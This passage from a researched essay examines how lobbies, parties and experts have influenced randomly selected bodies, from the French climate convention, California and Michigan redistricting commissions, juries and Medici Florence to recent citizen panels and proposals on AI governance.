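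Nobody has separated the effect of the lobbying from other causes. The pandemic had devastated the airlines, some ministers disliked the proposals anyway, and the constitution gave parliament the final say whatever the president had promised. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) treats the episode as a warning about a state that makes promises it can't keep. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is good evidence that the industries intended to weaken the proposals, weaker evidence that they caused the changes, and a dispute about whether each change harmed the public. If the industries captured anyone, it was ministers and officials, since the convention's members had already voted.

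After the vote, a majority of the members formed an association to defend the proposals, and some testified to the National Assembly's committee on the bill in February 2021. They could complain about the changes but had no power to stop them.

### Why a lobby may prefer to wait

An industry has practical reasons to hold off lobbying until a panel makes its recommendations, because it can't know in advance which of its products the members will target. The Convention's proposals ranged from housing to school meals, and a company that lobbied all 150 members from the start would have spent money on arguments about measures they never proposed. After the vote, it knows which measures to oppose and whom to lobby.

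The panel's power affects this choice. For example, suppose a measure would cost an industry 100 million euros if it became law, and the panel has a 50% chance of recommending it. A campaign aimed at members would lower that chance to 30%. If the panel recommends the measure, the industry can spend 5 million euros lobbying ministers, with a 60% chance of blocking it.

Once the panel has recommended the measure, the industry expects to lose 5 + 0.4 × 100 = 45 million euros. The campaign aimed at members avoids this loss 20% of the time, so it is worth 0.2 × 45 = 9 million. If the panel's decision were final, the industry could not lobby ministers afterwards, and the same campaign would be worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 million. If the campaign cost 15 million euros, the industry would therefore run it against a binding panel but not an advisory one.

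The numbers are invented, but the logic fits the Korean and French cases. In Korea the president's promise was credible, so both sides had good reason to focus on persuading the members. Macron's promise should have had the same effect, but the companies apparently doubted it, and they were right.

Some advocates of citizen bodies think weak panels are the ones at risk of capture. In demnext's *Politics Without Politicians*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls assemblies that remain purely advisory "prone to capture" and says they can create the illusion of giving people power. She seems right about those who commission a panel, since they can use its approval when it suits them and otherwise ignore it, but wrong about outside lobbies, which gain less from an advisory panel than from a powerful one. Giving a panel more power would probably reduce the danger from its commissioners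 and increase the danger from lobbies.

Making panels permanent, with fixed rules, involves a similar trade-off. In *Institutionalizing Deliberative Mini-Publics and the Politics of Strategic Use*, the political scientist Alan Marx predicts that fixed rules will restrain open interference but also push influence into less visible administrative choices. The unchecked expert shortlists in Ostbelgien are consistent with this prediction.

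### The absence of proven bribes

There is no proven case of a bribed member on any of these panels, or on the Belgian, British, Irish and Canadian ones. This is only weak evidence in favour of sortition, because the panels mostly gave advice, so few people had much reason to pay for a vote, and the rules for reporting lobbyists were not written with panel members in mind.

France's transparency authority, the HATVP, runs a public register of lobbying. Its *Répertoire des représentants d'intérêts* (2022) counts 11,105 declared activities for 2021, 62.5% of which mention parliament. Lobbyists must declare contacts with ministers, members of parliament and certain officials, but the authority's summary does not mention members of a citizens' convention. An organization must register only if someone in it lobbies as a main activity or makes at least ten contacts in a year, so a few dinners with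 panel members would probably not appear in the register.

Even the contacts that the register covers become public late, because lobbyists declare them only once a year. They also name only the category of official they approached. Les Amis de la Terre (2021), the French branch of Friends of the Earth, asked for quarterly declarations because, when the climate bill reached the Senate, the public could not yet see who had lobbied the National Assembly on it.

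The number of panels makes the record look more reassuring than it is. Suppose a check of all 733 exercises in the OECD's database found no bribes. If every bribe came to light, this would be strong evidence that fewer than about 0.4% of panels had one. If only one in 20 came to light, the same result would be compatible with bribery in up to 8% of panels. Most of the 733 also dealt with questions on which no company stood to lose much. For the five panels in Sydney, Korea, South Australia and France, where the stakes were high, finding no bribes would be compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, even if investigators caught every bribe.

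## Randomly drawn bodies with binding power

Some randomly selected bodies make binding decisions, which gives outsiders a much stronger motive to interfere with them than with advisory panels. Two American states let citizens draw electoral districts, which can decide who holds a seat for ten years. Trial juries can send people to prison, and a lottery filled the highest offices of state in Renaissance Florence.

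### California's partial lottery

In most American states the legislature draws the districts, so politicians can choose boundaries that keep them in office. California's voters transferred this power from their legislature to a Citizens Redistricting Commission, in 2008 for state seats and in 2010 for seats in Congress. The commission has 14 members, five from each of the two largest parties and four from neither.

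Chance determines only part of the membership. More than 30,000 people applied to join the first commission. The rules excluded anyone who had worked for a party or a campaign in the previous ten years, or whose immediate family had (*Adventures in Redistricting*, 2012, by Karin Mac Donald, the commission's main mapping consultant). The state auditor's office cut the applicants to 60 finalists in three groups: Democrats, Republicans and others. Four legislative leaders could then each strike up to two names from each group, according to the California Citizens Redistricting Commission. The auditor drew eight members at random from the remaining names (CBS News, *Lottery Selects Group To Draw Calif. District Maps*), and those eight chose the other six.

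This procedure gives officials more influence than a simple draw would. The USC Schwarzenegger Institute found that the leaders' strikes noticeably reduced the number of Latino applicants before the draw. If the leaders use all 24 strikes, 36 people remain for eight places, few enough for a lobby to research or befriend all of them in advance. The screening still seems to have kept politicians from choosing the first commission. Sonenshein (2013) interviewed all 14 members for *When the People Draw the Lines*, written for the League of Women Voters of California, and concluded that incumbents had little influence over the selection.

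The voting rule gives more protection. A map needs votes from at least three of the five Democrats, three of the five Republicans and three of the four unaligned members, so a party that wanted a slanted map would have to win over at least three members of the rival party. Blocking a map is much easier, because two of the unaligned members can do it.

### Testimony from disguised groups

Politicians who couldn't choose the commission's members tried to influence what the commission heard. The commission had promised to base its districts on testimony from local communities. In *How Democrats Fooled California's Redistricting Commission* (December 2011), ProPublica used internal emails and memos to reconstruct how Democratic members of Congress prepared some of that testimony. The Democrats met privately in March 2011 and agreed to plan by region. An aide, Alexis Marks, told them to say nothing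 about redistricting in public, because "anything can come back to haunt you."

The Democratic representative Jerry McNerney had won his seat by one percentage point. In April, a Facebook page called OneSanJoaquin began urging residents to ask for a district that kept San Joaquin County whole, and offered them maps and ready-made testimony. It looked like a Republican effort, but a lawful district containing the whole county had to include Democratic voters from the San Francisco Bay area. Paul Mitchell, a consultant McNerney had hired, had drawn the maps. More than a dozen people submitted the prepared testimony, and the commission members gave no sign of knowing where it came from. Democrats estimated that McNerney would have won the new district by seven points.

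In another case, Jennifer Wada asked the commission to add the town of Rosemead, a stronghold of Congresswoman Judy Chu, to Chu's district. Wada said she spoke for the Asian American Education Institute and the wider Asian American community. She didn't mention that she was a lobbyist who lived 400 miles away. The institute had no full-time employees, and a consultant on Chu's campaigns had registered its website. The commission drew the district as the group wanted and moved South El Monte, a mostly Latino town, into a more affluent district across the mountains.

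The members had made themselves easier to mislead by choosing not to look at any data on how a draft would affect the parties, although one of their mapping consultants warned against this. The law already forbade them to draw lines for partisan reasons, and they wanted to avoid bias, but without the data they couldn't tell when a supposedly local proposal would protect an incumbent. They also received about 30,000 pieces of testimony and documents, and ProPublica found no sign that they had an effective way to organize this material.

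Accounts differ on how much the campaign achieved. Forecasters had expected the Democrats to gain one or two congressional seats from the new map, but an internal party projection put the gain at six or seven. Doug Johnson, a fellow at the Rose Institute, told ProPublica that population changes explained very little of this. Sonenshein records that the institute had bid for the commission's mapping contract and lost, so Johnson was not a neutral witness. Zoe Lofgren, who led the state's Democratic delegation, replied that its members had the same right to comment as any citizen and did not control the result. Some commissioners said they knew some witnesses were trying to mislead them and that they had dealt with the worst attempts.

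California Common Cause (2011), which had campaigned for the commission, accused ProPublica of ignoring similar efforts by Republicans and the Tea Party. It also argued that no party would have planned a map that put two Democrats, Howard Berman and Brad Sherman, in the same district. The left-leaning blog Calitics quotes a response that 60% of this district came from Sherman's old seat and only 16% from Berman's, so Sherman still did well. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The politics of redistricting in California* (2011) called the Democrats' conduct dishonest but found "scant evidence" that it had made the process illegitimate.

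Figures for the whole state support the commission's defenders. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) found that the final maps placed 39 of 112 Democratic incumbents (35%) and 20 of 61 Republican incumbents (33%) in a district with another incumbent from their own party. Democrats won 38 of the state's 53 seats in Congress in 2012, four more than in 2010, although 2012 was also a better year for them nationally. A later PPIC study, *California's District Maps Are Generally Fair, Increase Competitiveness*, found a slight Democratic advantage that was smaller and less durable than the advantage from a typical gerrymander, a map drawn to favour a party.

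The emails are better evidence of intent than any found for an advisory panel. The evidence of effect is weaker, because the members might have kept San Joaquin County whole anyway. Disguised witnesses most likely shifted a few boundaries in favour of particular politicians but did not capture the map as a whole. Those shifts still matter to the people who live near the boundaries, as the mayor of South El Monte complained.

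### Voters set the commission's map aside

Common Cause (2023) evaluated the second commission, which formed in 2020, and concluded that its design reduced politicians' direct influence. Common Cause advocates such commissions, but the next attempt to change the map also suggests that politicians found the commission hard to control. In 2025, after Texas redrew its districts to gain Republican seats in Congress, California's Democratic leaders wrote a new congressional map themselves and asked voters to approve it.

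About 64% of voters approved Proposition 50 that November. It replaced the commission's congressional map with the legislature's, and the commission will not draw congressional districts again until after the 2030 census, according to *California Citizens Redistricting Commission*, an encyclopedia article.

The politicians acted in public and the commission's members took no part, so this was not capture of the commission. But a party that benefits from a new map had found a way to overrule a body it couldn't steer. The French government had weakened its convention's proposals through ministries and a parliamentary bill. California's leaders needed a statewide vote, which was slower, more expensive and more public, because the commission's power came from the state constitution.

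### Michigan's commission and its experts

Michigan voters created a similar commission in 2018. Two years later the secretary of state drew its 13 members at random from more than 9,000 applicants, taking four Democrats, four Republicans and five independents. The members knew little about redistricting, so they hired specialists. In Agee v. Benson, which Black residents of Detroit brought in March 2022, federal judges examined how much the members had relied on those specialists. Judge Raymond Kethledge wrote the main opinion (Kethledge (2023), in *Opinion and Order*). He had unusually good evidence, because the transcripts of the commission's meetings ran to more than 10,000 pages.

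The trouble began with the Voting Rights Act, a federal law that protects minority voters from two ways of weakening their vote. Mapmakers can split a minority among many districts so that it wins none, or pack it into a few that it wins by needlessly large margins. On 2 September 2021 Lisa Handley, a specialist in voting data, told the members that candidates whom Black voters preferred could win in Detroit-area districts that were only 35% to 40% Black. She said she was pointing out that districts did not need a Black majority, not recommending those percentages.

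Her estimate had a serious flaw. Of the 14 statewide elections she studied, 13 were general elections, in which Democrats of all races usually vote for the party's candidate. The other was a primary in which Black voters had shown no clear preference. Detroit is so strongly Democratic that the primary decides who wins, so her figures were almost no help in judging whether Black voters could elect the candidate they wanted. David Becker, a former Justice Department lawyer, had told the members in February to look at primaries.

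Bruce Adelson, the commission's Voting Rights Act lawyer, then told the members that adding more Black voters to a district than Handley estimated were necessary would count as illegal packing. He repeated this advice in various forms more than 100 times. Kethledge found no support for it in the Supreme Court's decisions.

In their first drafts, the members took account of neighbourhoods and other communities, and several districts came out mostly Black. On the evening of 13 September the commission's general counsel, Julianne Pastula, emailed its chair, Rebecca Szetela, to say that she and Adelson were "very concerned and alarmed" about packed districts. Members then began drawing districts that ran from Detroit into mostly white suburbs, like the spokes of a wheel. They checked the racial percentages as they worked and congratulated each other on reaching what Szetela called the "sweet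 spot". The table shows the Black share of the voting-age population in three state senate districts.

| Version of the senate map | District 3 | District 6 | District 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2021 | 51% | 77% | 64% |
| 15 September | 45% | 52% | 59% |
| 4 October | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| Final map, 28 December | 42% | 39% | 40% |

Many members disliked what they were doing. Cynthia Orton was uncomfortable with breaking up so many communities. Juanita Curry, who came from Detroit, said one district looked as if nobody cared about the city. On 4 October Anthony Eid identified the flaw in the analysis, which was that it left out the primaries, where the real choice happened. Adelson answered that they had to work with the data they had. Whenever members raised such doubts, the lawyers or other members reminded them that the state constitution ranked federal law above every other criterion.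 This was true, but the lawyers could still have misinterpreted federal law.

More than 200 people spoke at a hearing in Detroit on 20 October, and most criticized the maps. A week later the commission held its only closed meeting. The lawyers told members that some of the public's comments were misinformation and asked them to stop talking about adding or subtracting Black people. Members discussed using neighbourhoods to justify any changes instead. They later redrew some house districts on that basis, but the districts in the lawsuit stayed near the targets.

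Handley told staff on 9 December that she had found "a serious wrinkle". Six days later Szetela wrote to Pastula that she had learned of the problem and that Pastula had told staff not to inform the members until the week of the final vote. The members received Handley's report on 28 December, the day they voted. In it she wrote that she lacked the data to predict the primaries. Szetela asked for changes, but Pastula and Eid said there was no time, and the commission adopted the maps.

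In December 2023 the three judges unanimously struck down 13 districts, seven in the state house and six in the senate. The US constitution forbids a state from sorting voters mainly by race without an extremely good reason, and the judges held that the commission had done this. In a city that is almost 80% Black, 12 of the 13 districts were between 35% and 44% Black. The other was 19% Black, mostly because the members had moved Black voters there to lower the share next door. The judges barred further elections in these districts, but Michigan had already used them in 2022.

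The commission then drew new house and senate maps. The judges approved the house map in March 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Say New Michigan House Map Corrects Racial Gerrymandering*, 2024). A court-appointed expert found the senate map adequate, according to a filing by the commission (Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission, 2024).

### Why Michigan is a case of dependence on experts

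Nobody has shown that a faction deliberately steered Michigan's commission. Judge Janet Neff, who agreed with the result but thought Kethledge too harsh, saw no ill intent in anyone involved. She described Handley as one of the leading experts in the field and noted that Adelson had advised Arizona's commission. The pandemic had delayed the census data by six months, which left little time to check advice. This is consistent with an honest mistake that specialists repeated until it became hard to reverse.

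The new maps may have benefited the Democratic Party, which could look like capture. Spreading loyal Democrats from Detroit across suburban districts can help the party win more seats, and Handley told members in October that their changes had improved the maps' scores for partisan fairness. Democrats won both chambers in 2022 for the first time in almost 40 years. But many of the fiercest critics of the maps were Black Democrats from Detroit. The old maps had also probably packed Black voters into a few districts, so undoing that would have helped Democrats even if nobody intended it.

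The case does show how a party could capture such a body without approaching any of its 13 members. If a party had secretly chosen the lawyer, the members would have had the same advice and the same deadline, and most of the transcripts could have read the same way. Members voiced misgivings from mid-September until the final vote in late December, but the targets stayed, probably because both of their lawyers gave the same advice.

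Members of California's first commission handled their lawyers better. Sonenshein found from the transcripts that they did not defer blindly and asked whether advice reflected the law or only the adviser's preference. They also had little time, receiving an analysis of racial voting patterns in Los Angeles only 16 days before they had to finish drawing the maps. But California had screened its applicants, and several members already had experience with the Voting Rights Act. Screening may protect a body from its experts while giving more power to whoever does the screening. With only two commissions to compare, other differences between them could explain the result.

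Republicans and Democrats in California also tried to influence which experts the commission hired. Republicans lobbied for the Rose Institute as mapmaker, and Democratic emails obtained by ProPublica describe quiet work against some candidates for the commission's lawyer. The members hired a law firm whose two lead attorneys were a Democrat and a Republican, which made it harder for a partisan slant in the advice to go unnoticed.

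### Trial juries and outside contact

Trial juries take the idea of opposing advisers much further. Courts call jurors at random and compel them to serve, and the judge and lawyers question them to remove anyone with ties to the case. Each side presents its evidence in open court and challenges the other side's. The jury disbands after giving its verdict. Bagg's proposed oversight juries borrow most of this arrangement.

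American judges order jurors not to discuss the case with outsiders or research it. Bribing or threatening a juror is a serious crime. In Remmer v. United States (1954), someone had suggested to a juror that he could profit from a verdict for the defendant. The Supreme Court ruled that any private contact with a juror about the case is presumed harmful unless the government proves otherwise. A judge who fears tampering can keep jurors' names secret or have the jurors housed in a hotel.

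These rules do not stop every contact. Cheryl Thomas surveyed jurors in England and Wales for *Are Juries Fair?* (2010). In high-profile cases, 12% admitted looking up their case on the internet during the trial, compared with 5% in ordinary cases. Those are minimum figures, since some jurors will not admit to breaking a judge's order.

Nobody knows how often people bribe or threaten jurors, because courts can count only the attempts that someone discovers. In June 2024, during a fraud trial in Minnesota, a visitor left a bag containing about $120,000 at a juror's home and promised more if she voted to acquit. She called the police, the judge removed her and sequestered the others, and the jury convicted five of the seven defendants. In 1987, a jury acquitted the New York mafia boss John Gotti after one juror, George Pape, had taken a $60,000 bribe. The authorities learned of the bribe only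 after Gotti's deputy, Salvatore Gravano, agreed to cooperate in 1991.

In England, a 2003 law lets a judge try a case without a jury if there is a real danger of jury tampering that protecting the jurors can't remove. The first such trial, of men accused of a robbery at Heathrow airport, began in 2010 after earlier trials had collapsed, and courts have rarely used the power since. This suggests that tampering too serious to manage is uncommon, though it doesn't account for undetected bribes.

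A unanimity requirement lets a defendant block a conviction by corrupting a single juror. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each juror has a 0.1 probability of reporting an approach. A defendant who wants an acquittal and has to approach all 12 jurors stays undetected with probability 0.28. One who wants only to prevent a conviction has to approach one juror, and stays undetected with probability 0.9. The prosecution can usually retry the case after a deadlock, so the bribe may only delay a verdict.

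### Grand juries and a single source of information

In the American federal courts a different body drawn by lot, the grand jury, decides whether there is enough evidence to charge somebody with a serious crime. It has 16 to 23 members, and 12 must agree to bring charges. It meets in secret to protect witnesses and people who never face charges, which also makes outside pressure difficult. But the prosecutor chooses the witnesses, explains the law and drafts the charges, with no judge or defence lawyer in the room. In United States v. Williams (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that federal prosecutors have no duty to show grand jurors evidence that favours the suspect.

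Critics say grand juries do whatever the prosecutor wants. Sol Wachtler, New York's chief judge, remarked in 1985 that a prosecutor could get one to indict a ham sandwich. Federal statistics for 2010 list only 11 cases that ended because a grand jury refused to indict, compared with about 162,000 that prosecutors pursued. By contrast, about 17% of federal defendants who went to trial in 2022 were acquitted, based on Pew Research Center figures.

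The gap is only a rough measure of the prosecutor's influence, because many of the 162,000 cases never needed an indictment, prosecutors tend to drop weak cases, and a grand jury needs only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But grand jurors and trial jurors come from the same lists of citizens, so the lottery can't explain the difference. Trial jurors also hear the defense, which probably explains some of it.

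Grand jurors can still refuse to indict when they distrust the case. In August 2025 a grand jury in Washington declined to indict a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. That December two successive grand juries in Virginia declined to charge Letitia James, New York's attorney general, whose prosecution President Trump had publicly demanded. So one-sided information does not always decide the result. But prosecutors were able to take the James case to a second grand jury, and if they can keep trying new ones, they need only one to agree.

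### Florence and Athens

A faction can keep a lottery running while removing its effect, as happened in Florence. From the fourteenth century, the republic drew its nine chief magistrates by lot for two-month terms. Committees first voted on which citizens were fit for office. Officials called *accoppiatori* then sorted the approved names into leather bags, and other officials drew the winners from them.

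After Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, returned from exile in 1434, his allies controlled Florence's government through the *accoppiatori*, the officials who filled the bags from which names for public office were drawn. These officials put in a few hand-picked names instead of every eligible one. The public draw continued, but whoever was drawn was acceptable to the Medici. Nicolai Rubinstein traced the method in *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (1966). With interruptions, it helped the family dominate the city for 60 years without formally abolishing the republic.

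Short terms gave no protection because the Medici needed to win over only the few officials who prepared the bags of names, not each new group of magistrates. Special councils repeatedly extended those officials' powers. An official who controls the list can reduce an opponent's chance of selection to zero, which is more than a dishonest volunteer for a modern assembly can do by improving his own odds. In California, the choice of finalists and the strikes give officials a little of the same power, although the strikes are public and both parties have them.

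Athens made its juries hard to bribe. Hundreds of jurors usually heard a case, and in the fourth century BC officials allotted them to courts on the morning of the trial, so a litigant could not know in advance whom to bribe and would have had to bribe a great many jurors.

### Which protections held

The table compares the routes that people used, or could have used, to influence these bodies.

| Body | Route | What worked | What failed |
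|---|---|---|---|
| California's commission | Disguised witnesses | A majority needed in each political group | Members seldom checked whom witnesses represented |
| Michigan's commission | Advice from hired experts, with no proven capture | Full transcripts and review by a court | Both lawyers gave the same advice |
| Trial juries | Bribes to jurors | Opposing sides, a ban on contact, honest jurors | One corrupt juror can prevent a conviction |
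| Grand juries | Prosecutor's control of the evidence | Jurors' power to refuse | Nobody presents the other side |
| Florentine magistracy | Control of the names in the bags | Nothing for most of 60 years | Short terms, a public draw |

Trial juries are the only one of these bodies with a documented bribe to a member. This could mean that bribery is difficult, or that it is easy to hide unless someone like Gravano talks. The other routes are easier to document because they leave emails, transcripts or lists of names. They also required fewer people. McNerney's side needed one consultant and a few local residents, and the Medici needed a handful of officials.

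The lottery protected these bodies only where officials filled the pool honestly, and it did not protect them from misleading evidence. Opposition between interested parties protected them more. Trial jurors hear one side make a claim and the other side attack it, but Michigan's members heard residents' objections mainly through the lawyers whose advice the residents were attacking. California's cross-party vote supplied some opposition among the members, but Republican commissioners could not object to a Democratic witness whose affiliation was disguised.

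Openness had mixed effects. Michigan's transcripts let the judges see how the members had reached their decision, which private table discussions would have hidden. But the correction came two years later, after an election, and only because residents sued. In California, openness also helped the people trying to steer the commission. After it moved its meetings to Sacramento and stopped holding hearings around the state, anyone could still watch online. But mostly organized groups could afford to send somebody to respond. Eugene Lee of the Asian Pacific American Legal Center, which had helped ordinary residents take part, told ProPublica that his group did not have the money to do so.

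## Citizen panels on AI and the authority proposed for them

Citizen panels on AI have so far only given advice, but several people now want a randomly selected body to make binding decisions about AI. The advisory panels are the best guide to how such a body might work, particularly who would choose its questions and experts.

### Two European panels

In spring 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought 150 citizens together for three weekends to discuss virtual worlds, the online environments that companies such as Meta were promoting as the metaverse. The Commission hired a group of consultancies to run the panel. Petit and Oleart, who attended every session, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that one of the consultancies, Missions Publiques, had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the subject.

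The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", so members could discuss how to develop them but not whether to. Commission staff made up the largest group of experts, followed by academics, then company representatives and IT consultants. A director from the carmaker Renault spoke, and the organizers played the company's promotional video without offering a critical view. Members had to wait until the end of the first weekend for answers to their questions, and on the last weekend one still had to ask what the metaverse was. An improvised theatre troupe gave comic answers alongside those of the experts.

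Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation and the labour market. In its policy paper that July, the Commission cited the recommendations mostly on specific points or to support its own arguments.

The Belgian foreign ministry held a panel on AI itself in early 2024, while Belgium chaired meetings of the EU's governments. It also hired Missions Publiques. The ministry asked 60 Belgians how AI should develop in Europe, what its risks and opportunities were, and what politicians and companies should focus on. Most of the panel's more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, and none were critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. A reading list for members included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division.

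The organizers worried that members were too critical of AI and changed the speakers for the last weekend to restore the balance. Petit and Oleart say that no expert had attacked the technology outright. The members produced nine broad statements, which mostly stressed Europe's place in a global AI race. The ministry promised to pass them on to politicians, but the EU's institutions had agreed on their main AI law two months before the panel first met.

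Petit and Oleart call both panels "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used citizens to make existing policy look democratic. They add that technology companies had already shaped that policy by lobbying. Their evidence about how the organizers ran the panels is good, although in Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking groups. Their explanation of the results is weaker, because no comparison group heard different speakers and members might have favoured European investment in AI anyway. They also do not show that a company influenced the organizers. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the best evidence of intent is that the organizers in Belgium changed the speakers in response to members' opinions rather than to a gap in the evidence.

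### A Swiss assembly and an American one

The organizer of a panel can also have a stake in the answer. In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Center organized it with the University of Geneva and paid for it with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, an association that specializes in such assemblies, designed and ran the four-day event. The members chose their own five issues, but their main expert was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the Center and one of the organizers. He gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day.

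The members asked politicians for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL first among the possible recipients. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before the assembly. The French climate convention had likewise proposed strengthening the council that hosted it. Both groups may have come to respect their host for good reasons. Before the Swiss assembly, 57% of the 734 people who answered a survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members also proposed taxing AI providers that cause lasting job losses, which few people in the industry would want. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they had no other main speaker to compare with Salathé. Because a university centre commissioned the assembly, no public authority had to answer its 20 proposals.

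Snohomish County, near Seattle, did have an elected body waiting for its assembly's result. Its council voted 3–1 to hold an assembly on how the county should use AI, a subject one Republican and one Democratic member had suggested, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a program of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly and gathered the information for its members. Five foundations paid for it, according to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*.

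New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that the panel had 40 members. Civic Genius did select 40, but Greene Barrett reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final weekend. Losing more than a quarter of the members can undo much of the balance that quotas create, even if nobody intends it.

The speakers included academics, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a government purchasing company that also sponsored Greene Barrett's favourable article about the assembly. No county employees spoke because the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, as KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports. Several members objected that they couldn't question the people they were writing rules for. Keeping staff away removed one possible source of pressure,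 but members then heard from people in the technology business and not from the officials who use their products.

One member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that moderators kept steering the discussion away from the environmental effects of data centers. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that they had to focus on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and after some argument the moderators agreed to add them as an appendix. Members can therefore push back against an agenda, at least when they notice it and care enough to do the extra work.

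A recommendation needed 80% support, and 35 passed. One that narrowly failed would have had the county use AI to help employees but not to replace whole departments. It received 79%, which is 23 votes if all 29 members voted, so one more vote would have passed it. A company selling software to replace staff would have needed to win over only a single member. (The final report still listed the proposal as having broad support.)

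The members presented their report in July 2026. The council recognized their work that month (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), and councilmembers have said they will consider turning the recommendations into law. HeraldNet had reported that the council would explain which proposals it accepted or rejected, and why.

### Forums run by AI companies

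Some AI companies have consulted the public. In 2022 Meta held an online forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying on Meta's virtual reality platform. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, each gathered more than 1,000 people to discuss generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. These figures come from Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026). She admires the forums but regards them as one-off pilots that measured opinion. She does not say who paid for them, who chose the experts or whether Meta changed anything as a result. Because Meta was consulting on its own products, it had the same conflict of interest as a government department that consults on its own policy.

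In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model, and the model it trained on those principles was less biased in some respects than its usual one. But a small internal team, advised by outside experts and the model itself, wrote the new constitution that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026, which sets out the values it trains them to follow. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to test ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that program, says it fell far short of what a company of OpenAI's size could do.

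The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks that exercises like these have narrowed the debate about AI and democracy. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he summarizes an argument he made with Hahrie Han that companies ask panels about awkward questions, such as whether a chatbot should criticize public figures, but not about the ones that determine profits, such as who decides when to release a new model and who gets the money. The panel's advice doesn't bind the company, and its members have probably gone home by the time the public learns their conclusions. Farrell thinks many engineers sincerely like the idea, because a small sample that stands in for a whole population resembles the approximations they work with every day.

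His criticism bears on capture because a company that keeps profitable questions off the agenda has little reason to influence the members. Farrell and Han also put more weight on lasting groups that compete for power, such as parties and social movements. These groups could provide the kind of opposition that protects trial juries, but a panel hears from them only if its organizer invites them.

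### Why AI is an unusual subject

When the Bloomfield Track jury considered whether a road was damaging coral reefs, independent researchers could study the reefs. But AI companies control much of the evidence about how their most advanced models behave, and they employ many of the people best able to interpret it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Landemore and Tang (2026) object in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the companies would still engage the evaluators and define the risk limits they use.

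According to Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a body, which they will fund, to coordinate safety tests before release and reports of incidents. They modelled it on the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but Austin points out that a federal agency supervises that organization and none supervises the new body. A citizen body that depended on the new body's reports would be like a grand jury, which hears only the evidence the prosecutor presents.

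Guerrero's plan to draw experts at random from a whole field would work less well for panels on AI, because AI companies employ or fund many of the qualified people. If experts disclosed their funding, panel members would know whom to doubt, but disclosure would not provide an independent expert.

Governments may not be neutral organizers either. In September 2026, President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, then signed a voluntary safety agreement with them later that month. If his administration ran a panel on whether to slow AI, it would have a declared preference, as the British government did in its 2007 nuclear consultation.

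The sums could also be much larger. Suppose a binding decision would cost a company $1 billion. A campaign aimed at members that lowered the chance of that decision by 20 percentage points would be worth $200 million to the company. For a body of 100 people, that is $2 million per member, or four times the annual salary Guerrero proposes for his legislators.

The industry already spends on this scale to influence elections. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 ahead of the 2026 elections. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that favours regulating AI. The companies therefore do not all want the same rules, and a citizen body might benefit from hearing them argue against each other. It would benefit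 less on questions where they agree, such as how much outsiders may inspect.

A representative American body would probably be wary of the AI industry at first. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data center construction until safeguards are in place. Companies would thus have to change members' minds, perhaps with persuasive chatbots, which they are best able to build. Groups that oppose AI would only need to maintain members' existing views. Those groups could also try to capture the body, for example by urging their supporters to volunteer.

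### Three proposals for real authority

Landemore and Tang's plan is one of three recent proposals that would give citizens real influence over AI. Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. The second proposal is in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) by Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas. The third is in *How to Make AI Serve the Public* by One Project, an organization that promotes economic democracy.

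| Proposal | Who would serve | Power | What it says about capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang | A citizens' assembly as diverse as humanity | Help slow the development of the most advanced AI, as a witness that rivals trust | The assembly must be independent of AI companies and national governments |
| Frazier | 100 Americans, for two years | Choose three AI constitutions, one of which a company must adopt to win federal contracts | A representative group is less likely to favour narrow interests; nothing about lobbying members |
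| One Project | Citizens' assemblies, under a new international institution | Set goals and limits for AI and decide how to share the wealth it creates | The assemblies have "no donors to please" |

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which every hunter must cooperate to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. All the hunters would prefer the stag, but one who doubts the others will settle for a hare. Similarly, companies and governments might prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because they don't trust one another. The assembly would reassure each side that the others were keeping their promises.

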